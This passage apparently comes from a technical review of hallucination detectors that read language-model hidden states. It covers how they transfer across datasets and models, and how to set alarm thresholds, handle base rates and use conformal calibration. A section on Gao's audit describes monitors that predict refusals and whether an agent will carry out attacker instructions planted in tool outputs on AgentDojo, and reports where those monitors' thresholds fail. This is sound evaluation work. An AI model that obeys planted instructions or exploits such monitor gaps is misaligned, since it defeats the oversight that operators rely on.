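Transfer in the other direction failed too. Linear probes trained on SQuAD scored 0.45 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B and 0.54 with Llama-3-8B.

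### Between tasks, and between settings

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, keeping the model, the annotators and the definition of hallucination the same. Linear probes on Llama-2-7B scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on a new task. Their scores had little room to fall, however, because probes trained and tested on the same task at the same layer scored only 0.56 to 0.60.

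Random forests transferred better to question answering with Llama-3-8B. A forest trained on business descriptions scored 0.63 and one trained on summaries scored 0.61, compared with 0.74 for one trained on question answering itself. Some of what these classifiers learned evidently applied to more than one task, although the same forests did no better than chance on most other task pairs.

ReDeEP has settings to tune instead of a classifier to retrain. Using Llama-3-8B, Dubanowska and colleagues transferred these settings between RAGTruth and Dolly, another collection of answers based on supplied documents.

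| Tested on | Settings from the same dataset | Settings from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The settings from RAGTruth were useless on Dolly. Those from Dolly seem to work on RAGTruth, where they score 0.72, but the rule that flags all data-to-text answers scores about 0.73. The 0.72 could therefore come entirely from differences between tasks, in which case neither result shows successful transfer.

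### The PARALLAX transfer results

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained the PARALLAX probe on each of their six test sets in turn and tested it on all six, always with Llama-3.3-70B. Almost every set had a different source of labels, such as experts, reference answers or an automatic judge. The table compares these scores with the AUROCs in the study's main results.

| Test set | Main results | Transfer experiment, trained on the same set | Transfer experiment, trained on another set |
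|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.45–0.59 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50–0.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Legal questions | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46–0.53 |
| RAGTruth | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46–0.52 |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.31–0.73 |

The average over all 30 pairs of different datasets is 0.50, which is chance level, but half of those pairs can't be used to judge transfer. The probes trained on MedHallu, the legal questions and RAGTruth performed no better than chance even on their own datasets, so they had learned nothing that could carry over.

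The unexplained gap between HaluEval's two values recurs in every row, with the third column always lower than the second. Until someone explains it, the size of any transfer loss is unknown. For example, a probe trained on HaluEval scores 0.73 on HaluBench, which is 0.08 below one version of the HaluBench probe and 0.19 below the other.

The probe trained on TruthfulQA and the one trained on HaluBench have AUROCs within 0.001 of each other on MedHallu, TruthfulQA, the legal questions and RAGTruth. Probes fitted to different data would be unlikely to agree so closely on four test sets, so there may be an error in the experiment or the table.

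Transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench scored 0.73, more likely because a large share of HaluBench's answers come from HaluEval than because the datasets are similar. Hussain and Kantarcioglu present this as a success between datasets of the same kind, but they class HaluEval as supplied and HaluBench as live. Probes trained on RAGTruth, MedHallu and the legal questions scored 0.31 to 0.35 on HaluBench, too far below chance to be noise even if the test used only 100 answers. These probes tended to give sound answers higher hallucination scores, so an operator who relied on them would have done worse than one who chose answers at random.

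### Question sets of the same kind

Results are much better when every dataset asks short factual questions. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested a small neural network that reads hidden states from one middle layer. We call it HALT, its name in an earlier version of their paper, to avoid confusion with the PARALLAX probe. HALT can read the hidden states of the question alone or of both the question and the answer.

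They trained HALT on each of four datasets in turn and tested it on the others. The datasets were TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions (questions about people, places and other entities) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote all the answers, without access to documents. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, so hallucination here means a wrong answer. They used layer 19 throughout this experiment because choosing a layer on the target dataset would have given the detector information about that dataset.

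HALT's AUROCs on new datasets were mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 using the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 using the answer too. When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset and chose the best layer each time, the ranges were 0.82 to 0.87 and 0.87 to 0.94. HALT therefore scored lower on some pairs of training and test datasets, but still far above chance (0.5).

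Much of this success may come from recognizing difficult questions, since the version given only the question transferred nearly as well as the one given both. An operator can use such a cue directly to send hard questions to a stronger model, as Bhatnagar and colleagues propose.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with a different signal in *ICR Probe*. At each layer, they compare the direction in which a token's hidden state changes with the tokens that receive the most attention. Close agreement suggests that attention drives the change, and a large difference suggests that the feed-forward network does. They average the score over all tokens to get one number per layer, and a network with about 16,000 parameters turns these numbers into a prediction.

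The ICR Probe, SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe were trained separately on each of HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, then tested on the other three datasets. AUROC fell by an average of 8.6% for the ICR Probe, 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for the semantic entropy probe. The ICR Probe's AUROC never fell below 0.66.

The ICR Probe and SAPLMA differ by only 1.6 percentage points, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the difference. They attribute it to patterns in the model that do not depend on the dataset, but such a small difference across twelve pairs of datasets is weak evidence that one method transfers better than the other. It is more striking that SAPLMA held up so well here when it fell to 0.55 in the study by Dubanowska and colleagues. SAPLMA scored 0.69 to 0.72 when Zhang and colleagues trained it on SQuAD for three other models, so SQuAD being impossible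 for SAPLMA can't explain the 0.55.

The datasets in this experiment are more alike than those in the RAGTruth test. All four can be run as short question answering, and HaluEval and HotpotQA share source material. The main text does not state how the answers were labelled. If one rule or judge labelled all of them, transfer was also easier because the definition of hallucination stayed the same across datasets.

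### Long answers on new subjects

Short answers usually contain one claim that is right or wrong as a whole. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, studied long answers in which true and fabricated details are mixed. Their probes score every token, and each entity, such as a name, date or citation, gets the highest score among its tokens.

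Claude 4 Sonnet with web search labelled the entities as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated, so "hallucinated" here means that a web search did not confirm the entity, which is close to "false" but not the same. They trained the probes mainly on long answers to factual prompts, with some trivia questions added. The probes were not trained on two of the test sets, HealthBench (medical prompts) and MATH (mathematical problems). The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The adapted probe includes LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights.

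| Test set | Linear probe | Adapted probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual prompts, as in training | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| MATH | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Changing the subject to medicine did not measurably reduce detection performance. The model, the form of the answers and the labelling procedure all stayed the same, so the experiment tested only the change in subject matter. An operator would face this kind of shift if users started asking about a new field and their prompts still led to long factual answers.

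The labels contain many errors. Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the labelling procedure found 729 of them (81%). It also flagged 16% of the entities they had left unchanged. If the labels had these error rates on ordinary answers, and the detector did not share the labels' errors, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of at most about 0.82, whatever the share of hallucinated entities. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.91, above that limit, so either the procedure makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on the altered passages, or the probes have learned some of its mistakes. A person who checked 50 entities from ordinary answers agreed with 84% of the labels, but this sample is too small to show which explanation is right.

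MATH provides a partial check because its solutions are judged only as right or wrong, with no entities to label. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.86 suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to the labelling procedure. But Obeso and colleagues scored each MATH solution by its highest token score, which tends to rise with the number of tokens. If wrong solutions are also longer, length alone would produce some of the AUROC, and their main comparison has no length baseline. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 0.85 on MATH, about the same as semantic entropy.

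Transfer between short and long answers was uneven. Using linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues compared training on long answers with training on trivia:

- On trivia, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of those trained on trivia.
- On long answers, probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had.

The trivia probes may work partly by detecting questions that the model can't answer. This helps less with long answers, which can contain both a correct date and an invented name. The 0.10 gap matters for anyone who plans to monitor longer text, because most single-pass detectors have been validated on benchmarks of short questions, which are cheap to label.

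### Text written by another model

Operators can apply a detector to a new model in two ways. They can keep the detector's own language model and use it to process text that the new model wrote, or they can attach the old probe to the new model's hidden states. The evidence here concerns the first method.

Obeso and colleagues trained an adapted probe for each of five models on that model's answers, then tested each probe on the other four models' answers. AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers, though this figure may not hold for plain linear probes. Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge. In a related test, a probe on Mistral-Small-24B performed about equally well whether trained on Mistral's answers or Llama-3.1-8B's.

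Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built a detector entirely around this arrangement. An "observer" model reads the source document, the question and the finished answer, and generates nothing. A logistic probe on the observer's middle-layer hidden states, averaged over the answer, estimates whether the answer contains unsupported content. They trained the probe on 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth answers. On the 2,700 test answers, its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.89 with each of four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

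Six language models generated these answers, and all six also appear in the training data. To imitate a new model, Rathmayr and colleagues removed one model's answers at a time from training. They also removed that model's test prompts, which would otherwise have stayed in training because all six models answered the same prompts. With both removed, AUROC changed by −0.003 on average (interval −0.018 to +0.013). A new model therefore probably lowers AUROC by less than 0.02, at least among models from 2023. All six models date from that year, and newer ones may make subtler errors.

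An operator who updates the main model can therefore keep the previous one as an observer, and its probe may still work. The observer must then process every answer, which Rathmayr and colleagues found took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics processor, depending on the observer's size. The operator also gives up a supposed advantage of single-pass detectors, the ability to use what happened inside the model as it wrote the answer.

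Moving the probe itself to another observer is riskier. Rathmayr and colleagues expect their probes to fail in that case, though they did not test this. When they accidentally trained a probe at one numerical precision and ran it at another, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, even though the model was the same. Quantisation also changes numerical precision, so a benchmark result obtained at full precision may not apply to a quantised model.

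### Comparing the experiments

The next table shows what changed in each main test, who labelled the data, and how a detector trained on the target data performed, where the studies report it.

| Test | What changed | Labels in training and testing | Trained on target | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, RAGTruth to SQuAD (Dubanowska and colleagues) | Dataset, labeller, definition | People, then Llama-3-70B | 0.69 | 0.51 |
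| Linear probe, between RAGTruth tasks (Dubanowska and colleagues) | Task | People for both | 0.56–0.60 | 0.45–0.56 |
| HALT with answers, four question sets (Bhatnagar and colleagues) | Dataset | GPT-4o for both | 0.87–0.94 | mostly 0.75–0.93 |
| Linear probe, factual prompts to HealthBench (Obeso and colleagues) | Subject | Claude with search for both | not given | 0.87 |
| Observer probe, RAGTruth to HaluEval questions (Rathmayr and colleagues) | Dataset, labeller, writers | People, then constructed pairs | not given | 0.84–0.94 |
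| Observer probe, RAGTruth to HaluEval dialogue | Dataset, task, labeller, writers | People, then constructed pairs | not given | 0.68–0.80 |
| Observer probe, RAGTruth to HaluEval summaries | Dataset, labeller, writers | People, then constructed pairs | not given | 0.64–0.70 |

Distance between datasets explains part of the pattern. HALT moved between sets of factual questions, and the probes for long answers moved to a new subject but kept the same form of answer. However, a shared task name is poor evidence that a detector will transfer. The observer probes scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's, and linear probes failed to transfer between RAGTruth's question-answering task and SQuAD, even though the two look similar.

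### Labels and definitions

HALT and the probes for long answers were each trained and tested with the same labeller. A change of labeller therefore could not have lowered their scores, but errors shared with the labeller may have raised them. For example, the probe would look just as successful on HealthBench if it had learned which kinds of entity Claude's search tends not to confirm.

Noisy labels alone cannot explain the failure on SQuAD, because a probe trained on SQuAD reached 0.69 against the same labels. Different definitions of hallucination might contribute. A judge that compares a SQuAD answer with the reference may accept a true but unsupported addition that RAGTruth's annotators would have marked as a hallucination.

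Rathmayr and colleagues trained observer probes to predict correctness, using up to 428,619 answers to questions without documents, labelled by word overlap with reference answers. On RAGTruth, where the target is instead support from the source, these probes scored 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on 15,090 RAGTruth answers. The two groups of probes also differed in layer, numerical precision and number of features. After allowing for the number of features, the gap was 0.08 to 0.21.

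Even the AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72 may not reflect transfer from "false" to "unsupported", because answer length alone has an AUROC of 0.66 on the same test set. For an operator who cares whether documents support the answers, a modest number of labelled answers from that setting seems more useful than a much larger number labelled for correctness.

### Shortcuts shared by two datasets

Two datasets sometimes share a shortcut, so a detector's success on the second does not rule shortcuts out, though it is usually taken as evidence against them. For three of the four observers, the probes did better on HaluEval's questions than on RAGTruth's own question-answering task. Detectors rarely improve on unfamiliar data, so HaluEval's questions are probably easier in some way that has little to do with the probe.

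Answer length is one possible explanation. In RAGTruth's question-answering task, longer answers are more often hallucinated, and length alone predicts hallucination with an AUROC of 0.71. If a probe learned from RAGTruth to rate longer answers as more likely to be hallucinated, that could account for much of its HaluEval score, because HaluEval's correct answers are very short.

Rathmayr and colleagues checked for the effect of answer length on RAGTruth. When they compared only answers of similar length, the largest observer's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. This shows that the probe uses plenty of information besides length on RAGTruth, but they report no such check for HaluEval. The results on dialogue and summaries, where the probes scored lower but still above chance, might better indicate how the probes would perform on new data.

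A transfer test therefore needs the same controls as an ordinary benchmark, applied to the second dataset as well as the first.

### Training data and probe design

Some detectors that failed to transfer were weak to begin with. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 RAGTruth answers, each described by 49,164 numbers, and their probe scored 0.47 on the rest of the sample. Rathmayr and colleagues used about 38 times as many answers and reduced each hidden state to 512 numbers. In both studies the detecting model had not written the answers, so access to the hidden states of the model that wrote them is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

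Reducing the hidden states mattered because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can memorize its training answers. Without the reduction, the probe on the 14-billion-parameter observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training data and 0.80 on the test data. With it, the training and test scores differed by at most about 0.01 for each of the four observers. A stronger penalty on large weights (regularization) worked equally well.

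Averaging hidden states over the answer also helped, beating the hidden states of a single token by at least 0.07 in cross-validation on 5,000 RAGTruth answers. Dubanowska and colleagues used the last token and had about 2,500 training answers for each model, so a better version of the linear probe might transfer better than theirs did. The most direct test would be to run the averaged, reduced probe on SQuAD, which none of these studies did.

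### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Sometimes a model answers wrongly because it lacks the fact and guesses. At other times it can produce the right answer under another prompt, or it has learned a common misconception and repeats it with confidence. A guess is likely to leave signs of uncertainty in the hidden states, but a confident error may look much like a correct answer.

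Hussain and Kantarcioglu give this as the reason for one of their oddest results. A detector based on how much hidden states vary between sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluBench but 0.27 on TruthfulQA, where many of the wrong answers are popular myths. Low variation was a sign of error on TruthfulQA, the opposite of the pattern on HaluBench. The explanation is plausible, but the figures should be treated with caution because the sampled answers in this study may all have been identical.

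A different mix of errors changes a detector's overall AUROC, even if the detector handles each kind of error as well as before. If its AUROC is 0.85 for errors from ignorance and 0.50 for confident errors, both measured against the same correct answers, its overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of error is.

| Share of errors from ignorance | Share of confident errors | Overall AUROC |
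|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.78 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.61 |

A benchmark of obscure trivia might resemble the first row, and a service whose users ask about widely misunderstood subjects might resemble the second. Upgrading the model could also move a deployment towards the second row, if the new model knows facts the old one guessed at but has the same misconceptions. Detectors may transfer well among HALT's four datasets partly because missing knowledge causes most of the errors in all of them.

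An evaluator can estimate the mix of error types by asking the model each question several times in different words. If the model sometimes answers correctly, its wrong answers are probably not due to missing knowledge. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, the error is confident. Reporting AUROC separately for these groups would show whether a detector that transfers between two benchmarks can also find errors that are rare in both.

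## Thresholds, base rates and false alarms

A detector that ranks answers well still needs a threshold for raising alarms, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that a useful one exists. AUROC is the average sensitivity over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. An operator whose staff review every flagged answer may be able to tolerate false alarms on only 5% of sound answers, and the range up to 5% carries a twentieth of the weight in that average. In the extreme case, a detector could catch no hallucinations until it flagged 5% of sound answers, catch all of them beyond that point, and still have an AUROC of 0.95.

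Most detectors are less extreme. The table shows the share of hallucinated answers a detector catches if the scores of hallucinated and sound answers follow normal distributions with equal variance.

| AUROC | Caught at 10% false alarms | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 39% | 26% | 9% |
| 0.85 | 57% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.92 | 76% | 63% | 37% |

Mrykhin and Malykh's trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.762. If its scores followed this pattern, it would miss about three quarters of the wrong answers at a 5% false-alarm rate.

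### Base rates and the meaning of an alarm

Even at a fixed threshold, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 scores 1,000 answers in each of two settings.

| | Half the answers hallucinated | One in twenty hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 500 | 50 |
| of which flagged | 400 | 40 |
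| Sound answers | 500 | 950 |
| of which flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 400/450 = 89% | 40/135 = 30% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are hallucinated | 100/550 = 18% | 10/865 = 1% |

AUROC is the same in both settings. For yes-or-no verdicts it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.85, whatever the base rate.

For a base rate π, the share of alarms that are right is

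π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

At this sensitivity, at least half the alarms will be right only if the false-alarm rate is at most 4.2% when one answer in twenty is hallucinated, and at most 0.8% when one in a hundred is.

Base rates vary this much in practice. In the RAGTruth test set that Rathmayr and colleagues used, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers contained unsupported content, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's answers to the same prompts. At these rates, 45% of the example detector's alarms would be correct for GPT-4 and 91% for Mistral-7B.

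An operator may also struggle to establish the base rate, because it depends on who or what labels the answers. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five automatic verifiers check whether cited passages supported the claims in AI-written research summaries. The share of citations rated as unsupported in the same summaries ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. About 20% of the example detector's alarms would be correct at the lower base rate, and about 64% at the higher one.

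### Scores as probabilities

Some operators want a score they can read as a probability. A detector is calibrated if 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are hallucinated, and the same holds for every other score. Evaluators usually measure calibration with expected calibration error, which they compute by grouping answers by score, taking the gap between the average score and the actual share of hallucinated answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

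Calibration and ranking are separate properties. A detector that gives every answer a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, the best-calibrated method had a calibration error of 0.083 but an AUROC of only 0.527. Another method had a higher AUROC of 0.638 but a calibration error of 0.372. Of the answers it scored between 0.05 and 0.20, 39% to 69% were hallucinated.

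If a detector's scores are calibrated, an operator can choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a hallucinated answer is nine times as bad as reviewing a sound one, the operator should flag every answer with a probability of hallucination above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10.

A change in the base rate breaks calibration even if the detector itself works as before. Under pure label shift, each score's odds, p/(1 − p), change by the same factor:

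new odds = old odds × [π_use/(1 − π_use)] / [π_test/(1 − π_test)].

Suppose a detector was calibrated on data where half the answers were hallucinated, but only one in twenty is hallucinated in deployment. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/19, or 0.0526. A score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4, which become 4 × 0.0526 = 0.21 after correction, a probability of about 17%. To flag answers with a true probability above 0.10, the operator would have to raise the threshold on the original scores from 0.10 to 0.68. The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate. Because it doesn't change the order of the answers, AUROC stays the same and doesn't reveal the miscalibration.

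Rathmayr and colleagues tested probes without a correction. On the whole RAGTruth test set, where 34.9% of answers are hallucinated, the calibration error was 0.073 to 0.088, and the probe on the largest observer had an F1 of 0.763 at a threshold of 0.5. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, with base rates near 10%, that probe's F1 fell to about 0.40, although its AUROC was still above 0.8.

The lower base rate could explain most of that drop. A detector with a fixed sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.85 would have an F1 of 0.77 at the overall base rate and about 0.5 at 10%. Rathmayr and colleagues also gave both classes equal total weight in training, which in principle calibrates the scores to a 50% base rate. A score of 0.5 would then mean only that an answer is as likely to be hallucinated as the average answer. They advise anyone whose base rate differs from RAGTruth's to set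 a new threshold.

### How many sound answers a threshold needs

An operator can instead choose a threshold that limits false alarms without treating scores as probabilities. This requires only scores for sound answers from the setting where the detector will run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies a standard statistical result that gives the smallest number of such answers needed.

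An evaluator can collect m independent sound answers, set the threshold at their highest score, and flag only answers that score above it. The false-alarm rate will be at most α if at least one of the m scores is in the top α share of all scores that sound answers receive in this setting. The rate can exceed α only if all m scores fall below that share, which has probability (1 − α)^m.

To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, the evaluator needs

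(1 − α)^m ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives m log(1 − α) ≤ log δ. Since log(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 sound answers, none of which the detector flags (log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4). A 10% limit requires 29 sound answers, and a 1% limit requires 299. If 30% of answers are hallucinated, the evaluator would have to label about 84 randomly chosen answers to find 59 sound ones.

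The formula uses only the rank of the scores, so it applies to any detector but does not measure how many hallucinated answers the threshold will catch. With only 59 sound answers, the threshold is stricter than necessary, and its false-alarm rate will average 1 in 60, or 1.7%. With more sound answers, the evaluator can lower the threshold and bring the false-alarm rate closer to the limit. At the same confidence, 100 sound answers allow a threshold at the second-highest score, for an average false-alarm rate of 2.0%, and 372 allow one at the twelfth-highest, for 3.2%.

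The answers must be independent. Fifty-nine answers about the same contract could all receive similar scores and reveal little about other contracts. One of Gao's tests, on agents operating business software through a browser, had only 23 independent task templates for calibration. This was too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as a failure to find a threshold, although the measured false-alarm rate was zero.

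### From claims to whole answers

Some detectors score each claim or name in an answer separately, so one long answer gives them many chances to raise a false alarm. If each sound claim has a 5% chance of triggering one and the claims are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer with n sound claims is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n.

| Claims in the answer | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
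| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

The share of claims a detector flags doesn't by itself determine the share of answers with at least one flag, because claims in the same answer are rarely independent. With ten claims per answer and 5% of claims flagged, 5% of answers would be flagged if all ten claims always triggered the detector together, and 50% if no two ever did.

This matters most when an alarm affects the whole answer, for example by causing the system to withhold it or send it to a reviewer. If false alarms are independent across claims, limiting them to 5% of ten-claim answers requires a rate of about 0.5% per claim. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence would take 585 independent sound claims, by the formula for m.

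Calibrating on whole answers is easier. The evaluator collects at least 59 entirely sound answers, takes the highest claim score in each, and sets the threshold from those values. This requires no assumption about how the claims depend on one another, but the answers must resemble those the deployed model gives, including in length. If users later ask for longer answers, the false-alarm rate will rise even if the detector handles each claim as before.

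### Gao's audit

Gao fixed thresholds in advance for several monitors that read hidden states, then measured how the monitors performed on new cases. The monitors predict outcomes such as whether a model will refuse a request or an agent will follow a malicious instruction. None of them detects hallucinations, but hallucination detectors also need a threshold to turn scores into alarms.

The most informative test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the text returned by an agent's tools contains instructions planted by an attacker. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each case ten times. The monitor read the model's hidden states just after the agent received the planted instructions, and used them to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. For each case, Gao counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and a detection if it flagged any unsafe attempt.

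In the table, "combined" monitors use both hidden states and text. The AUROC in the last row is for single attempts, and the others are for whole requests or cases.

| Target and monitor | AUROC | False alarms / caught, 5% limit | False alarms / caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
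| Planted instructions, last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| Planted instructions, combined | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| Planted instructions, average over tokens | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |

The monitor in the last row had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The different units partly explain the contrast, because the monitor's threshold had to exceed the highest safe score across ten attempts in nearly every calibration case. With only 38 cases, the true detection rate could be as high as 9%. Gao had planned for at least 40 cases and therefore labels the evidence insufficient.

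The thresholds for two other monitors, shown in the third and fourth rows, were meant to give at most 10% false alarms but gave 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that the last-token monitor would have about a 0.2% chance of a result this bad if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. A text-only monitor also reached 20.0%, so the problem is not specific to hidden states.

False alarms can also affect mainly one group of users. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of all cases, but every false alarm occurred in tasks involving the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

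The detector with the highest AUROC can make a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor for the range up to 10% false alarms. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The benefit is not reliable, since a version trained for the 5% range did worse than the original.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a similar transfer failure for jailbreak detectors. Their thresholds were set for a 5% false alarm rate on curated prompts, but the detectors did not keep to that rate on prompts from real users, regardless of the size of the calibration set.

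### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a general method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the distribution of scores. Goo and colleagues use it to limit missed hallucinations, which they define as citations whose passage does not support the claim. A separate 3-billion-parameter model reads each claim and passage and estimates the probability of support, so a low score suggests a hallucination.

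To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, they collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The system flags every citation with a score at or below the threshold. With 99 unsupported citations and a 90% target, k is 90. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among the old ones, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. An operator who wants to limit false alarms instead can apply the same procedure to the scores of sound answers.

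The argument assumes that the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

The standard conformal guarantee applies to the average false-alarm rate over possible calibration sets, so it is weaker than the guarantee behind the figure of 59. Nineteen sound answers are enough to set a conformal threshold with an average rate of 5%. But an operator uses one threshold, and with 19 answers there is a 38% chance (0.95^19) that its false-alarm rate is above 5%. With 59 answers, that chance is below 5%.

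### Realised error rates

Goo and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on QASA, a collection of questions about research papers, and met their targets on other QASA examples. The unsupported passages in QASA were other passages from the same paper, and the verifier rejected them easily. The team then applied the same thresholds to SciFact, where people had labelled scientific claims as unsupported by passages on the same topic.

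| Target | Caught on QASA | Caught on SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 98% | 61% |

Unsupported claims had an average support score of 0.20 on QASA and 0.50 on SciFact, so a threshold set to catch 90% of them on QASA missed 63% on SciFact. Recalibrating on examples like those seen in use restored the 90% guarantee but produced more flags. The QASA threshold flagged only 2.5% to 6.1% of citations in AI-written answers. Because it missed so many of the harder errors, that range probably understates the review work a real 90% guarantee would require.

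Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a method that deletes doubtful claims instead of flagging them. It scores each claim in an answer and removes those below a threshold, chosen so that all remaining claims are factual in, say, 90% of answers. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 but a different model wrote the test answers, factuality could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Factuality also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones.

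Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but many more answers then had no claims left. An empty answer counts as factual under this measure, so the system can meet its target by returning empty answers.

A conformal guarantee also inherits the errors of its labels. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine several detection scores and limit false alarms by calibrating on questions the model answers correctly. For each score they compute a conformal p-value,

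(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration scores),

and raise an alarm if any of the p-values is small enough, after a correction for testing several at once. A question counts as answered correctly if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers have a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. That rule rejects many correct answers that are longer than the reference, so the false-alarm limit does not cover them.

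None of these three studies uses a single-pass probe. The conformal argument would apply to a probe's scores in the same way, and it would still depend on calibration data that match deployment.

### Weighted versions

When the mix of inputs changes but nothing else does, an operator can adjust the threshold with the same importance weights used to correct benchmark results. Suppose a threshold gives false alarms on 3% of sound answers about short documents and 13% of those about long ones. If 80% of the sound answers in the calibration data are about short documents, the overall false alarm rate is 5%. If 70% of the sound answers in use are about long documents, the rate rises to 10%. Weighted conformal calibration applies the weights to the calibration answers, then raises the threshold until the weighted rate is back at 5%.

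When only the base rate of hallucinations changes (pure label shift), the detector's scores on sound answers keep the same distribution. A threshold set only on sound answers therefore keeps its false-alarm rate and needs no correction.

The weights require knowledge of the inputs in use or a sample of them. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, avoid this requirement by giving more weight to calibration questions whose text is similar to the new question. They tested the method on wrong answers from Llama-3-8B, using 100 different mixtures of trivia questions and school mathematics problems. Standard conformal thresholds caught about the target share of wrong answers on average, but the share varied widely between mixtures. It varied less with the similarity weights. The evidence for these weights is experimental, since the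 paper's formal guarantees cover related methods that use a classifier to identify the type of question.

This test was fairly favourable, since both kinds of question appeared in the calibration data and only their proportions changed. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) also weights calibration data by prompt similarity, and reports that this weighting came closer to its targets than the standard method did when the subject of multiple-choice questions changed.

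An operator can't tell from monitoring for shift when a threshold has failed. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of business data from the COVID-19 period, two standard tests detected a shift in every prediction task, including those where the conformal guarantee held up well.

Weighting also can't correct the threshold when the same answer is sound in one setting but not in another. The two tax services have identical inputs, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change, even though its false-alarm rate is four times as high in country B as in country A.

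## Measuring a detector on live traffic

An operator can have people label a random sample of real answers, which avoids most of the assumptions needed to infer a detector's performance from benchmarks. The result applies directly to the operator's own users, model and prompt, and the labels use the operator's own definition of hallucination. The labeling requires skilled reviewers, who spend much of their time on answers the detector did not flag.

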